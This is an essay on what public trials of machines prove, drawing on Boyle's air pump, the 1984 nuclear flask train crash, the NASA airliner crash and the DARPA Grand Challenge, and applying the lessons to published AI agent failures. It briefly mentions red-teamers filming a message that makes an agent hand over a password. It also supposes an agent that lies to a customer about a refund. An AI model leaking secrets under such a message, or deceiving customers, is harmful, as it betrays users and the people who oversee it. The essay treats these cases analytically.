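# Public demonstrations of AI agent failures and their effect on risk perception

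## What a public trial of a machine can prove

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Engineers call the software, tools, memory and instructions that make the model work as an agent its scaffolding. Since 2025, companies, nonprofits and journalists have let agents run shops, a café, charity drives and social networks in public view and published accounts of what went wrong. In late 2025, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* let an agent built on a model from the AI company Anthropic run a vending machine in its newsroom, and reporters talked it into giving the stock away.

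Readers can conclude from that story that agents are gullible, that they cannot run a business, that nobody should trust them with money, or only that reporters like to make machines fail. These conclusions need different evidence. Historians and sociologists of science have been asking since the 1980s what a public trial of a machine proves. They studied an air pump, intercontinental missiles and a train crash, but most of their questions also apply to agents.

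A public demonstration is an arranged event in which an audience sees a machine do something or fail to do it. A field trial, such as the newsroom vending machine, takes place in the real world, among people and events that the organisers do not fully control. In a staged trial, the organisers write or arrange the situation in advance, as when a laboratory invents a company, fills its mailboxes with made-up emails and watches what an agent does with them.

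### Boyle's air pump and its distant witnesses

In 1658 and 1659 the natural philosopher Robert Boyle had a machine built that pumped the air out of a glass globe of about thirty quarts. He could put a barometer or a mouse inside and record what happened as the air left. Very few people could check his results, because the pump was expensive and hard to operate. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) traces at most six or seven pumps in the decade after its invention. Boyle held that a result became a matter of fact only when many people could vouch for it, much as a court wants more than one witness to a murder. He therefore needed a way to get more witnesses.

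One solution was to run the pump before an assembly. The Royal Society, London's new scientific academy, brought it into its public rooms, and Boyle's collaborator Robert Hooke proposed that those present sign the record. For an important trial Boyle named his witnesses, among them the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren, because an Oxford professor's word counted for more than a peasant's. He also tried to get other people to repeat the work, and published his procedures in detail. This mostly failed, and seven years later he had heard "but of one or two engines" that anyone had got working.

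Shapin considers the written report by far the most powerful of Boyle's methods. A report could describe a trial so clearly that readers no longer felt the need to attend or repeat it, which Shapin calls virtual witnessing. The term is easily extended to films and computer logs. Boyle wrote long sentences full of circumstantial detail. He paid for engravings that showed his own pump, including its shadows and fittings, where a simple diagram would have explained the principle. He kept what he called "a conspicuous interval" on the page between his observations and his interpretation of them. He also reported his failures, including the leaks, partly to comfort beginners and partly to assure readers that he was not hiding inconvenient results.

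An AI company that publishes its own agent's blunders reports failure much as Boyle did. Its chat screenshots are as densely detailed as his engravings, and its candour wins trust in the same way. But as Shapin points out in Boyle's case, the mishaps in a report are always a selection, since nobody can write down every circumstance that might have affected a trial. Vivid detail about one episode is good evidence that it took place, but not evidence about the episodes the writer left out, which virtual witnesses have no way to check.

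Boyle's air pump was also good publicity. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on Boyle and his critic Thomas Hobbes, describes how the Royal Society brought out the pump for distinguished guests such as the Danish ambassador in 1661 and the Duchess of Newcastle in 1667. When the Society expected the King in 1664, its members worried about what else could impress him, since he already knew the pump. Wren wrote that serious philosophy alone might be too dry and conjuring tricks too frivolous. The right experiment needed "something of pomp" and ought to "surprise with some unexpected effect". A wish to impress an audience therefore does not by itself discredit a trial, or it would discredit much of early experimental science. Hobbes's objection to the apparatus is more useful. He argued that the globe was never empty, so Boyle had misdescribed what he saw in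 it. The equivalent question about an agent is whether odd behaviour came from the model, the scaffolding or something a person typed, and a published anecdote seldom contains enough information to answer it.

### Experiments and demonstrations

Boyle knew how his showpieces for visitors would turn out, but not how his working experiments would. The sociologist Harry Collins made this into a general distinction between demonstrations and experiments in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), after Britain's electricity board had crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask for the television cameras. Collins and Pinch retold the episode in *Crash!* (2002). The people who run an experiment do not know what will happen, and specialists may go on arguing about the result long after they have it. A demonstration displays a result that its organisers already regard as settled. They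 have prepared and often rehearsed it, and if it goes wrong they will look for a fault in the arrangements before they doubt the principle.

Collins worried about audiences mistaking demonstrations for experiments, though he had no objection to demonstrations themselves, which every physics teacher depends on. The small group of specialists disputing a result, which he called the core set, know how much judgement goes into interpreting it. People further away see a clean performance with one apparent meaning, and may become more certain than anyone who was close to the work.

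The published failures of AI agents do not fit neatly on either side of this line. When an agent runs a shop for a month, nobody rehearses it and the outcome is open. But the organisers know the ending by the time they write the article or cut the video, and they choose the scenes that lead up to it. An open trial can thus reach the public as a display, without any dishonesty. In other cases, the failure itself is the settled result. Security specialists practise red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. A red-teamer who has found a message that makes an agent hand over a password, and who then films the trick for an audience, is giving a demonstration in Collins's strict sense. It proves that the trick works, but the audience would need the records of the earlier experiment to learn how many other tricks the specialist tried first and how often this one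 fails.

### From the test to the world

Even a complete report of an open trial describes only how a machine behaved in the trial, while people mostly want to know how it will behave in use. Trevor Pinch, in *Testing, One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993), called the inference from one to the other projection. It depends on a judgement that the test resembles real use in the respects that matter. The test cannot show this by itself, so somebody has to defend the judgement on other grounds.

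Donald MacKenzie's *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989) examines whether missile tests can show how accurate the missiles would be in a war. The United States tested its intercontinental missiles by firing them from California at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that small differences, such as in gravity along the new path, might throw the missiles off target by more than the test results allowed. The missile engineers answered that they understood these effects and had corrected for them. Only a nuclear war could have tested this directly. MacKenzie concluded that logic and measurement do not fully explain why people accept most test results as fact. Acceptance also depends on recognised practitioners agreeing about what counts as an adequate test. He called tests "always open to challenge", in a passage that Marres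 and Stark quote in *Put to the Test* (2020).

Disliking a test is not grounds for dismissing it. A critic who disputes a projection from test to use has to name a difference between the two and give a reason to think it matters. With an agent, the model in the trial may be older than the one on sale, since developers now replace models every few months. The scaffolding may be cruder, or a person may be checking orders behind the scenes. Reporters who treat the agent as a game are harsher on it than most office workers would be, but probably gentler than professional thieves. A newsroom trial could therefore overstate or understate the risk in an ordinary shop, and a critic who mentions only one of these possibilities is being one-sided.

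Putting the machine into service does not always avoid the problem. *Ballistic missile defence and the politics of testing* examines the American system for shooting down missiles in mid-flight, which the George W. Bush administration deployed early, partly on the argument that deployment would allow "learning by doing". Deployment did not produce that learning, because an interceptor waiting in its silo for an attack does not meet any missiles.

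Later sociologists have widened the subject. According to the ASA Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021), Claude Rosental's *The Demonstration Society* (2021) treats public demonstrations as tools to prove, persuade and promote, and also as a basic form of exchange between people. Marres and Stark argue that engineers increasingly run their tests in everyday settings and change those settings by doing so. For example, once newsroom staff know that the AI agent running their vending machine is on trial, they act as testers rather than customers, which changes the setting that was supposed to make the trial realistic.

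### One failure in five hundred conversations

Much of the disagreement about published failures comes from confusing whether a behaviour can happen with how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to establish that it can happen (an existence claim). Establishing how often it happens (a rate claim) requires a count of all the trials, including the uneventful ones.

Suppose an agent holds 500 separate conversations with customers, and its owner publishes the worst one, in which the agent fails badly. If *p* is the true chance of such a failure in any one conversation, the chance that all 500 go well is (1 − *p*)^500, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^500.

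| True failure rate | Failures to expect in 500 conversations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | over 99.99% |

An owner whose agent fails in one of every hundred conversations will almost certainly have a failure to publish, and so will an owner whose agent fails in one of every ten. A published failure therefore barely helps anyone tell the two agents apart. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should move only from 50% to about 50.2% in favour of the higher one. The story may still be appalling, and it may be important for other reasons.

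A full count of failures across the 500 conversations would settle whether the agent is the better or the worse one. The better agent should produce about 5 failures and the worse one about 50. If 20 or more failures are taken to indicate the worse agent, the chance of misidentifying either agent is below one in 100,000. The owner has this count or could get it by reading the conversations, but readers usually do not have it.

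The first row of the table limits the argument. If somebody had claimed that the agent fails only once in 100,000 conversations, a single failure in 500 would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring if the claim were true. But the reader needs to know that the failure came from only 500 conversations. Even an agent that fails once in 100,000 conversations would fail about a hundred times in ten million, so a single failure found among that many would be expected. Selection affects evidence of success in the same way. An owner who publishes the best of 500 conversations has shown that the agent can do well, but even a quite unreliable agent can do well occasionally.

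When a trial produces no failures, statisticians can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate with the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If *n* independent trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This limit is the failure rate *p* at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of happening, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For a small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean run of 500 conversations is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, and lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The approximation fails when *n* is very small, but the equation still holds. For one successful trial it gives an upper limit of 95%,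 so even a spectacular success, taken purely as a count, rules out almost nothing. People who find it convincing are relying on something else, usually an engineering argument about why the machine should behave the same way every time.

An agent that runs one shop for a month and remembers its earlier dealings does not provide thirty independent trials. If a customer persuades it on the second day that staff get a discount, it may repeat the mistake in every later sale, and counting that as either one failure or two hundred would be misleading. Repairing the scaffolding halfway through also complicates the count, because the sales before and after the repair come from different systems. Field trials are realistic largely because earlier events affect later ones, but this also makes them poorly suited to estimating failure rates. Staged trials can be run hundreds of times from the same starting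 point, so they give better counts, but only of behaviour in an invented situation.

### Being unable and behaving badly

Counting failures also requires deciding which kinds to count. In a competence failure, the agent could not do the task. For example, it misreads a price list and sells at a loss, or forgets an order. In a conduct failure, the agent did something it should not have done, such as lying to a supplier. Press accounts tend to mix the two because both make good stories, but they bear on different worries. The forgotten order should matter a great deal to someone who fears that firms will hand important work to unreliable software. It may even reassure someone who fears capable systems that deceive the people in charge of them, and who should care more about the lie.

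Competence failures are hard to interpret as evidence about risk. An agent that cannot keep a snack shop solvent looks weak, and so unlikely to take over anything, but it also looks unreliable, and so likely to cause accidents if it has access to a bank account. After watching the same failure, one person can become more worried overall and another less, without either reasoning badly. Psychologists have tested how people react when an AI system errs, but their experiments measure trust in the system more often than fear of it.

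The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. The agent may have misread an error message from the payment system, or it may have read the message correctly, noted that the refund had failed, and lied to the customer. The customer sees the same sentence either way, and can tell which happened only from a log of the agent's actions, if the log is detailed enough. The difference also matters for predicting how better models will behave. They should misread less often, but there is no similar general reason to expect them to lie less, since deceiving somebody over several weeks also takes skill.

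### Why a small failure can be big news

Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, as distinct from its measured frequency. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as whether the risk was voluntary and how well science understood it. Two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and unfair in whom they hurt. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable or delayed in their harm. Among lay people, dread correlated most closely with how risky they judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths much more closely.

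Slovic also explained why the public reaction to an accident can be far out of proportion to the damage. He proposed that an accident has signal value, the extent to which people take it as evidence about a whole technology. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm, because people believe they understand railways. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to heavier regulation and public opposition for the whole nuclear industry, because people took it as a warning of what reactors might do.

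By this reasoning, an AI agent's failure in a shop could have high signal value because the technology is new and most people cannot see how it works, even though the loss is only a few hundred dollars and vending machines don't inspire dread. But signal value describes what an audience infers, and the audience may be inferring too much. Treating one failure as evidence about all agents is both a projection and a claim about how often they fail, and the 500 conversations show that the story may contain little evidence for that rate.

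*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, describes how reporters, scientists, officials and campaigners strengthen or weaken news of a hazard as they pass it on, by choosing what to repeat and what to compare it with. The public's response can then affect sales, laws and other industries that look similar. The framework is loose enough to fit nearly any episode after the fact, but it is still a useful warning against treating headlines and page views, which measure amplification, as a measure of belief. To find out whether a demonstration changed anyone's mind, a researcher has to survey people before and after it, or compare those who saw it with similar people who did not.

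## The 1984 crash tests of a nuclear fuel flask and an airliner

On 17 July 1984, the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, drove an unmanned train at 100 miles per hour into a steel flask of the kind that carried its spent nuclear fuel. This crash, at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, led Collins to separate demonstrations from experiments. Less than five months later, two American agencies crashed an airliner in the California desert to show that a fuel additive could prevent fires. The flask survived the collision, but the airliner burned. The engineers left detailed records of both events, so what the cameras showed can be compared with what people close to the work thought they had learned.

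### The flask and the train

The Board had sent spent fuel by rail for some twenty years, in more than 7,000 journeys, without an accident that released radioactivity. Blythe, Hart and colleagues report in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* that people were still anxious. The Board had demonstrated the strength of its flasks only with scale models, and the official tests involved speeds well below those of a train. International rules required a flask to withstand, among other tests, a nine-metre fall onto an unyielding target, which it would hit at about 30 miles per hour.

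In response, the Board set up a four-year, £4 million programme. Its engineers and the firm Ove Arup ran over a hundred tests on components, model flasks and other test pieces, and developed computer models. On 6 March 1984 they dropped a full-size flask from nine metres in front of an audience at Cheddar in Somerset. The flask's peak deceleration was 164 times the acceleration of gravity, close to the 151 and 156 predicted from half-scale and quarter-scale models. This was good evidence that a scale model could be used in place of the real flask.

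The train crash came last. The Central Electricity Generating Board told its guests in a handout, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), that it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. The Board added that the crash was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise", although it would collect data.

The organisers tried to make the test look hard on the flask. They filled it with water at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), several times its normal operating pressure, and put in steel bars to represent the fuel. They laid it on its side on a wagon without wheels, so that the locomotive would strike the joint between the lid and the body. They placed a valve in the path of the impact and lined up the locomotive's wheels and tow-hook to do the most damage to the lid bolts. The 140-tonne locomotive had a limit of 90 miles per hour, so engineers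 tuned it to reach 100.

About 2,000 spectators watched the crash from grandstands, and national television broadcast it live. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* (1984) describes music and refreshment tents, and puts the cost at £1.6 million, including £2,000 paid to landowners for disturbing the pheasants. Protesters got through the fence with a banner and delayed the crash by about nine minutes. The organisers could have stopped the train with magnets in the track if it had caught fire or run too slowly, but they did not need to.

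The impact wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask 55 metres, leaving a gouge in its lid. Published figures for the lost pressure vary. The Railway Magazine gives 0.2 psi, but the best figure is the engineers' measurement, a fall from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, or about 0.29 psi. This may not be a real loss. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) points out that the gauge could barely detect so small a change and that a different water level inside the flask could also explain it. If the loss was real, it amounted to about half a litre of water.

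Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera afterwards that the public ought to be convinced. Collins and Pinch quote him as saying that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

### What the critics disputed

Collins and Pinch report objections to the choice of flask, its position on the track and the idea that no worse crash was possible. The engineering papers help readers judge how serious these objections were.

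The flask came from a new supply that the Board was introducing to replace its original design. Its makers had forged the body from a single block of steel to avoid welds. The Board explained that a flask that had never held fuel was easier to prepare, because the best workshops for the job had no licence to handle radioactive material. That was a sensible reason, but the test did not show that the old design would also pass. Welds were also an engineering concern because, in the programme's own tests, structures made from welded plates did not follow the usual scaling rules, and small models underestimated the damage at full size. Those tests concerned parts such as detachable shock absorbers, so they suggest a possible problem with older flasks but do not establish one.

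The flask's placement is easier to defend, because the engineers had used calculations and quarter-scale crashes to look for the position that would damage it most. A critic could still object that the flask was free to slide along an open track, when in a real accident something solid might have stood behind it. The engineers calculated that the force peaked within the first tenth of a second, before most of the sliding, but that result would not apply to a second impact against rock.

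Worse accidents were possible, although the Board's handout described the flask's position as the worst imaginable. According to Tso and colleagues, the engineers surveyed 1,535 kilometres of route and found 937 bridges that flasks crossed. They visited 77 of these, and 55 had structures higher than nine metres, the tallest 50 metres above the ground. Tunnel mouths in bare rock were another hazard.

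The engineers answered that such accidents were very unlikely. They estimated that a crash like the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years at the traffic levels of the time, and a fall onto rock from more than 20 metres about once in 100 million years. They had therefore chosen the accident with the worst combination of likelihood and severity. Such estimates multiply several proportions, so an error in any of them affects the result, and a decade of accident records is too short to test a figure of once in 100 million years.

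### A spectacular crash and a harsher drop

The Central Electricity Generating Board told its guests before the crash that the peak force would be only about half that of the nine-metre drop, so the engineers did not need the crash to prove that the flask was strong. Instruments recorded 29 meganewtons in the crash, against 75 in the drop at Cheddar. The drop was slower but harsher because its target did not give way, and the whole impact lasted about 15 milliseconds. In the crash, the front of the locomotive crumpled, which looked alarming on television but protected the flask by spreading the force over a longer time.

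Treated as a single random trial, the crash puts an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, and counting the drop as a second pass lowers that limit only to about 78%. The engineers' confidence rested on the agreement between calculations, small models and full-size flasks, and on their choice of harsh conditions. A viewer who concluded from the film that the flasks were safe may well have been right, but the film did not give the reasons. According to The Railway Magazine, the Board admitted that the crash had only confirmed the model tests at considerably greater expense, but thought the money well spent if it calmed the public.

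Nobody seems to have published a survey of opinion from before and after the crash, so it is unclear whether it changed people's minds. Tso and colleagues put the worldwide audience at hundreds of millions within a day, but that figure doesn't show whether viewers were persuaded. Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, a post for the National Railway Museum, writes that the critics mostly fell silent, but his account draws on a souvenir booklet in which the Board congratulated itself. One objector moved on to a different complaint, asking what use safe transport was if the reprocessing plant at Sellafield then leaked radioactive material into the sea. A committee of the London Assembly, founded in 2000, later investigated nuclear waste trains in the capital, so the political argument had not ended for good.

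### The airliner that was not supposed to burn

The American crash had a more uncertain purpose. Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* recounts that passengers sometimes survived the impact of an air crash and then died in the fire. Fuel escaping from a torn wing can form a mist, which ignites into a fireball. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hoped to prevent this with anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel containing a long-chain polymer. The polymer could clog an engine's filters, so each engine needed a device called a degrader to turn the fuel back into something close to ordinary kerosene before burning it.

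The FAA and NASA spent more than four years preparing the test. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) describes 14 preliminary flights of an old Boeing 720 with safety pilots on board. For the last flight, on 1 December 1984, a pilot on the ground was to land the empty aircraft by remote control with its wheels up and its wings level. Eight steel posts would then slice open the wings and release the fuel, leaving the fuselage intact. The organisers had laid gravel to create sparks, according to Time's *A jet crashes on purpose*, but they expected no large fire.

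The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) compares the plan with the actual impact:

| | Planned | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 145 to 155 knots | 149 knots |
| Rate of descent | 15 to 20 feet per second | 18.5 feet per second |
| Landing point | At most 125 feet short of the target | Engine 410 feet short, fuselage 281 feet short |
| Heading | Within 1° of the runway | About 13° to the left |
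| Roll | Within 1° of level | Swinging through about 15° |

The aircraft came down at the right speed but crooked. It had drifted across the centreline near the ground, and the pilot's corrections set it rolling from side to side. The left outer engine hit first and the aircraft swung round, and one of the steel posts tore into the right inner engine. The post broke the fuel, oil and hydraulic lines, and a fire started about a tenth of a second later. Fuel from the torn wing poured onto the fire. The damaged engine also sheltered the spot from the oncoming air, which gave the fuel longer to catch fire. Other posts pierced the fuselage and let burning fuel inside. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

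The press had good reason to see the test as a failure, since it was meant to prevent a fireball. *Back to the lab*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial published three days later, called the test "hardly reassuring" and urged the FAA to drop its plan to require the additive until it had something better. Time reported that officials were disappointed, but noted that the crash had not been a total failure, because sensors and cameras had recorded what happens when a large jet hits the ground.

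The fuel test met its second aim, since the engines ran normally on the treated fuel until the impact. The FAA found that the fire around the fuselage had died down within nine seconds, leaving the paint and markings visible, and credited the additive with reducing its intensity. The fire that later burned out the cabin came from fuel that had entered through the holes. The FAA concluded that the additive had given limited but still significant protection. A proper test of that conclusion would have required crashing another airliner in the same crooked way with ordinary fuel.

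Collins would expect organisers to blame the arrangements when a demonstration goes wrong, and blaming the crooked landing fits that pattern. The explanation was nevertheless detailed and physically plausible. It does not excuse the additive's failure, because pilots in real emergencies also land crooked, and a fuel that works only in crashes that go as planned would be a poor basis for a rule. The fire showed that the additive can fail in a crash that people could otherwise have survived, but not how often this would happen. The FAA planned to recreate the conditions in smaller tests and to search past accident reports for the share of survivable crashes that resembled this one.

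### Certainty at a distance

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe how distant audiences are more certain, and he applies the idea to distance in time as well.

Later accounts of the airliner crash support him. The FAA's 1987 report gave the additive partial credit. NASA's 2009 fact sheet described the fuel as "ineffective in reducing the propagation or intensity of fire", although it mentioned that proponents had argued otherwise. Air Facts' *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016) called the whole test "bold but ill-conceived". None of these judgements is absurd, but over time the accounts have come to leave out most of the engineering doubts.

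Distance from the work does not explain all the certainty. Marshall ran the organisation that tested the flask, yet he sounded surer than its engineers, who concluded that even their successful scale models called for some caution. He also had a public to reassure and an industry to defend. Someone in that position is tempted to overstate a clean televised result, however much he knows about the work.

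There seems to be no survey of what the American public thought of the airliner crash either. The effect on policy is clearer, since the FAA cancelled its plan to require the additive. But airlines had already objected that the additive needed more testing, so it is hard to tell how much the fireball changed officials' minds and how much it strengthened existing objections.

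## The DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 to 2007

The flask and the airliner each crashed only once, but the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, was repeated. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, first held it in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and no vehicle finished. When DARPA held it again nineteen months later, five vehicles finished. In 2007 a third contest, the Urban Challenge, moved the vehicles to the streets of a disused military base.

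| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

### The design of the race

In its defence act for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than ten years of military-funded research had by 2002 produced little more than a few slow prototypes. Congress had also allowed DARPA to award cash prizes. In February 2003 the agency's director, Anthony Tether, announced the Grand Challenge, a race offering $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross the desert within ten hours with nobody on board or steering remotely.

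The teams ranged from high-school students to Carnegie Mellon University, which spent at least $3 million. DARPA cut the field to 25 and then, after a week of qualifying runs at a speedway, to 15. According to The New Atlantis, officials handed over the route about three hours before the start, as a list of 2,000 coordinates from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The vehicles left five minutes apart, with the strongest contenders first. A DARPA crew followed each one and could stop it by remote control if it endangered people or wildlife. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) points out that the course had no moving obstacles.

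The organisers of both 1984 crashes had prepared the machines themselves. DARPA set the task, but the teams had to prepare their own vehicles and raise their own money, so DARPA could not rehearse the result. In Collins's terms the race was an experiment, though DARPA staged it like a demonstration, with bleachers, an announcer and press conferences.

### Seven miles in 2004

According to The New Atlantis, six of the fifteen vehicles went nowhere on 13 March 2004, and five more stopped within two miles. The other four travelled 5.2, 6.0, 6.7 and 7.4 miles. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), a report from the scene, reports that only thirteen vehicles started, because two teams withdrew at the last minute. The New Atlantis presumably counts those two among the six that went nowhere.

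The vehicles failed for different reasons. Virginia Tech's brakes locked at the start. Team ENSCO's six-wheeler drove into the bushes and flipped over after a few hundred yards. The California Institute of Technology's vehicle went through a fence, wrapped barbed wire around its axle, returned to the road and stopped for good. TerraMax, a large military truck, stopped after 1.2 miles to restart its computer and then could not determine its position. The Golem Group's pickup stalled on a hill at 5.2 miles because the team had limited the accelerator to half its travel. Carnegie Mellon's Humvee, Sandstorm, went furthest. It knocked off its front sensors, strayed from the route, got stuck on a rock and spun its wheels until the rubber caught fire.

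Spectators near the start saw the worst performances but missed the best vehicles' breakdowns, which happened miles away in the desert. Even the teams knew little about what was happening, because DARPA did not let them ride in the control vehicles. The leader of Caltech's team stood among the spectators with a mobile phone, trying to find out why his truck had stopped.

Much of the press called the race a failure. One spectator told Route Fifty it was "a good day for the tow-truck drivers." Years later, the journalist Alex Davies called the race a "convulsing funeral pyre" in a history of driverless cars that Undark's *Book Review* (2021) discusses. But DARPA was "very, very satisfied", according to its spokeswoman, Jan Walker, whom Sohn's *Robots on a Rocky Road* quoted the month after the race. Tether said it hadn't mattered whether anybody finished, because DARPA wanted to interest people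 in the problem.

DARPA had planned for the possibility that nobody would win. Its programme manager, Colonel Jose Negron, had said that it would repeat the race until somebody won or its authority to award prizes expired in 2007. But in 2003 he had also told the military communications association AFCEA that a team could win at the first attempt, so it is fair to suspect Tether of lowering the bar after the event. The press judged the race by whether any vehicle could do the task, while DARPA judged it by whether it drew useful people to the problem, which it could have done even though every vehicle failed. Tether estimated that the teams' research was worth four or five times the $13 million budgeted for the event, though he was not a neutral judge.

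The causes of the breakdowns were more informative than the distances the vehicles covered. Golem's truck might have climbed the hill with a different accelerator limit, which a team can reset in an afternoon. Other faults were harder to fix. Before the race, the DARPA manager Larry Jackel had found that the best research vehicles refused to drive through tall weeds or shallow puddles because they mistook them for solid barriers. An engineer with the full list of faults could reasonably have expected a large improvement within a year or two, but a newspaper reader who knew only that the best vehicle had covered a twentieth of the course had no way to judge how much to expect.

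### Five finishers in 2005

DARPA announced a second race the next day. DARPA (2006) describes the preparations in a report to Congress. Of the 195 teams that applied, 136 sent in videos and 118 received a visit from two officials, who watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course. According to Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*, Princeton's car hit several dustbins during the officials' first visit and qualified only after a second visit in August. At the speedway, 43 semi-finalists drove a 2.5-mile course with a tunnel that blocked satellite navigation signals. DARPA sent the best 23 to the desert. It had kept the area around the route closed since July, and gave each team the exact route two hours before it started.

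On 8 October 2005, Stanley, a Volkswagen entered by Stanford University, finished first in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm came in about 11 minutes later, ahead of the university's other vehicle, H1ghlander, and Kat-5, entered by a Louisiana insurance company. DARPA stopped the truck TerraMax at sunset so that the crew following it would not have to drive in the dark. It idled in the desert overnight and finished the next day. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

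The jump from 7 miles to 132 probably exaggerates the progress, because the hard parts came early in the 2004 course and late in the 2005 course. In 2004, steep, narrow slopes began about five miles out, and the four leading vehicles all stopped among them. The 2005 course got harder in stages and ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road with a sheer drop beside it. A vehicle that could follow a flat track but not handle a mountain might have covered 7 miles of the first course and more than 100 of the second. Still, five vehicles got through the pass, and four of them finished with more than two hours to spare, so the success did not depend on one lucky run.

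DARPA published the distance each finalist covered and named the 20 semi-finalists it had eliminated, so readers could choose a sensible group for calculating the completion rate. The finishers made up 22% of the finalists, 12% of the semi-finalists and less than 3% of the applicants.

### H1ghlander's engine

DARPA valued the contest partly because it allowed "direct evaluation and comparison" of rival technologies. The agency told Congress that the race was largely a contest of software, because every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing at a fairly high speed, and it praised "the success of the learning-based approach". Stanford had used machine learning, in which software improves from examples, for part of Stanley's driving. Observers could easily conclude that Stanford's methods had beaten Carnegie Mellon's.

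H1ghlander, a favourite, started first, but midway through the race its engine began to lose power and at times stalled. Stanley overtook it near the 100-mile mark. Nobody could explain the trouble until a reunion of competitors twelve years later. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) identifies the suspected cause as a small electronic controller for the fuel injectors, which made the engine weaken or die when pressed. An earlier roll-over may have damaged it. The average speeds in DARPA's report put H1ghlander about 20 minutes behind Stanley, the winner. Robohub gives the margin as 11 minutes, but that was Stanley's lead over Sandstorm.

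Nobody can say whether H1ghlander would have won with a sound engine. The result is still a fair comparison of complete vehicles, since a vehicle that damages its own engine in a roll-over has a real weakness, and a soldier waiting for supplies would not care which part had failed. But it is weak evidence about the software, because each vehicle drove the course only once and the finishing times of Carnegie Mellon's two entries differed by almost as much as those of Sandstorm and Stanley.

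The ranking still had consequences, since Google hired Stanford's leader, Sebastian Thrun, to start its driverless-car project. According to Robohub, a different winner probably wouldn't have changed much, because Google was close to Stanford and also hired Chris Urmson, who had led the work on H1ghlander.

### From an empty desert to traffic

DARPA told Congress that the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that driverless vehicles can cross rugged terrain at speeds and distances useful to the military. This was justified as a claim about what was possible. The agency also acknowledged that operating safely among people in towns remained a challenge.

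McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, tried to put a number on the vehicles' reliability. They were engineers from Ford, the parts maker Delphi and the University of Michigan, and several of them had entered the contests. If failures occur at random at an average rate of *α* per mile, the chance of driving *x* miles without one is e^(−*αx*). Setting this equal to the share of finalists that finished in 2005 gives

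*α* = −ln(5/23) / 132 ≈ 0.012,

or about one failure every 86 miles. American drivers at the time covered about 1.1 million miles for each injury and 69 million for each death. McBride and colleagues concluded that people were about ten thousand times better at avoiding minor accidents, and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones.

They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is rough. Getting a truck stuck in sand is much less serious than injuring a passenger, and the formula treats all 23 vehicles as equally reliable, though the finishers were probably much better than the rest. But Stanley's run alone is weak evidence of high reliability. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 132 miles without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 44 miles. Even if the comparison with human drivers were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the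 vehicles would still be far behind.

The desert race also required different skills from ordinary driving. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the desert methods bear little resemblance to those a car needs on ordinary roads, because the vehicles basically followed a set path and swerved around obstacles. This slightly understates Stanley's ability. On Beer Bottle Pass the set path did not match the drivable ground, and Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*, quotes the Stanford team's finding that driving 66 centimetres further left "would have been fatal in many places". But Stanley did not have to predict what other drivers would do, as a car on ordinary roads must.

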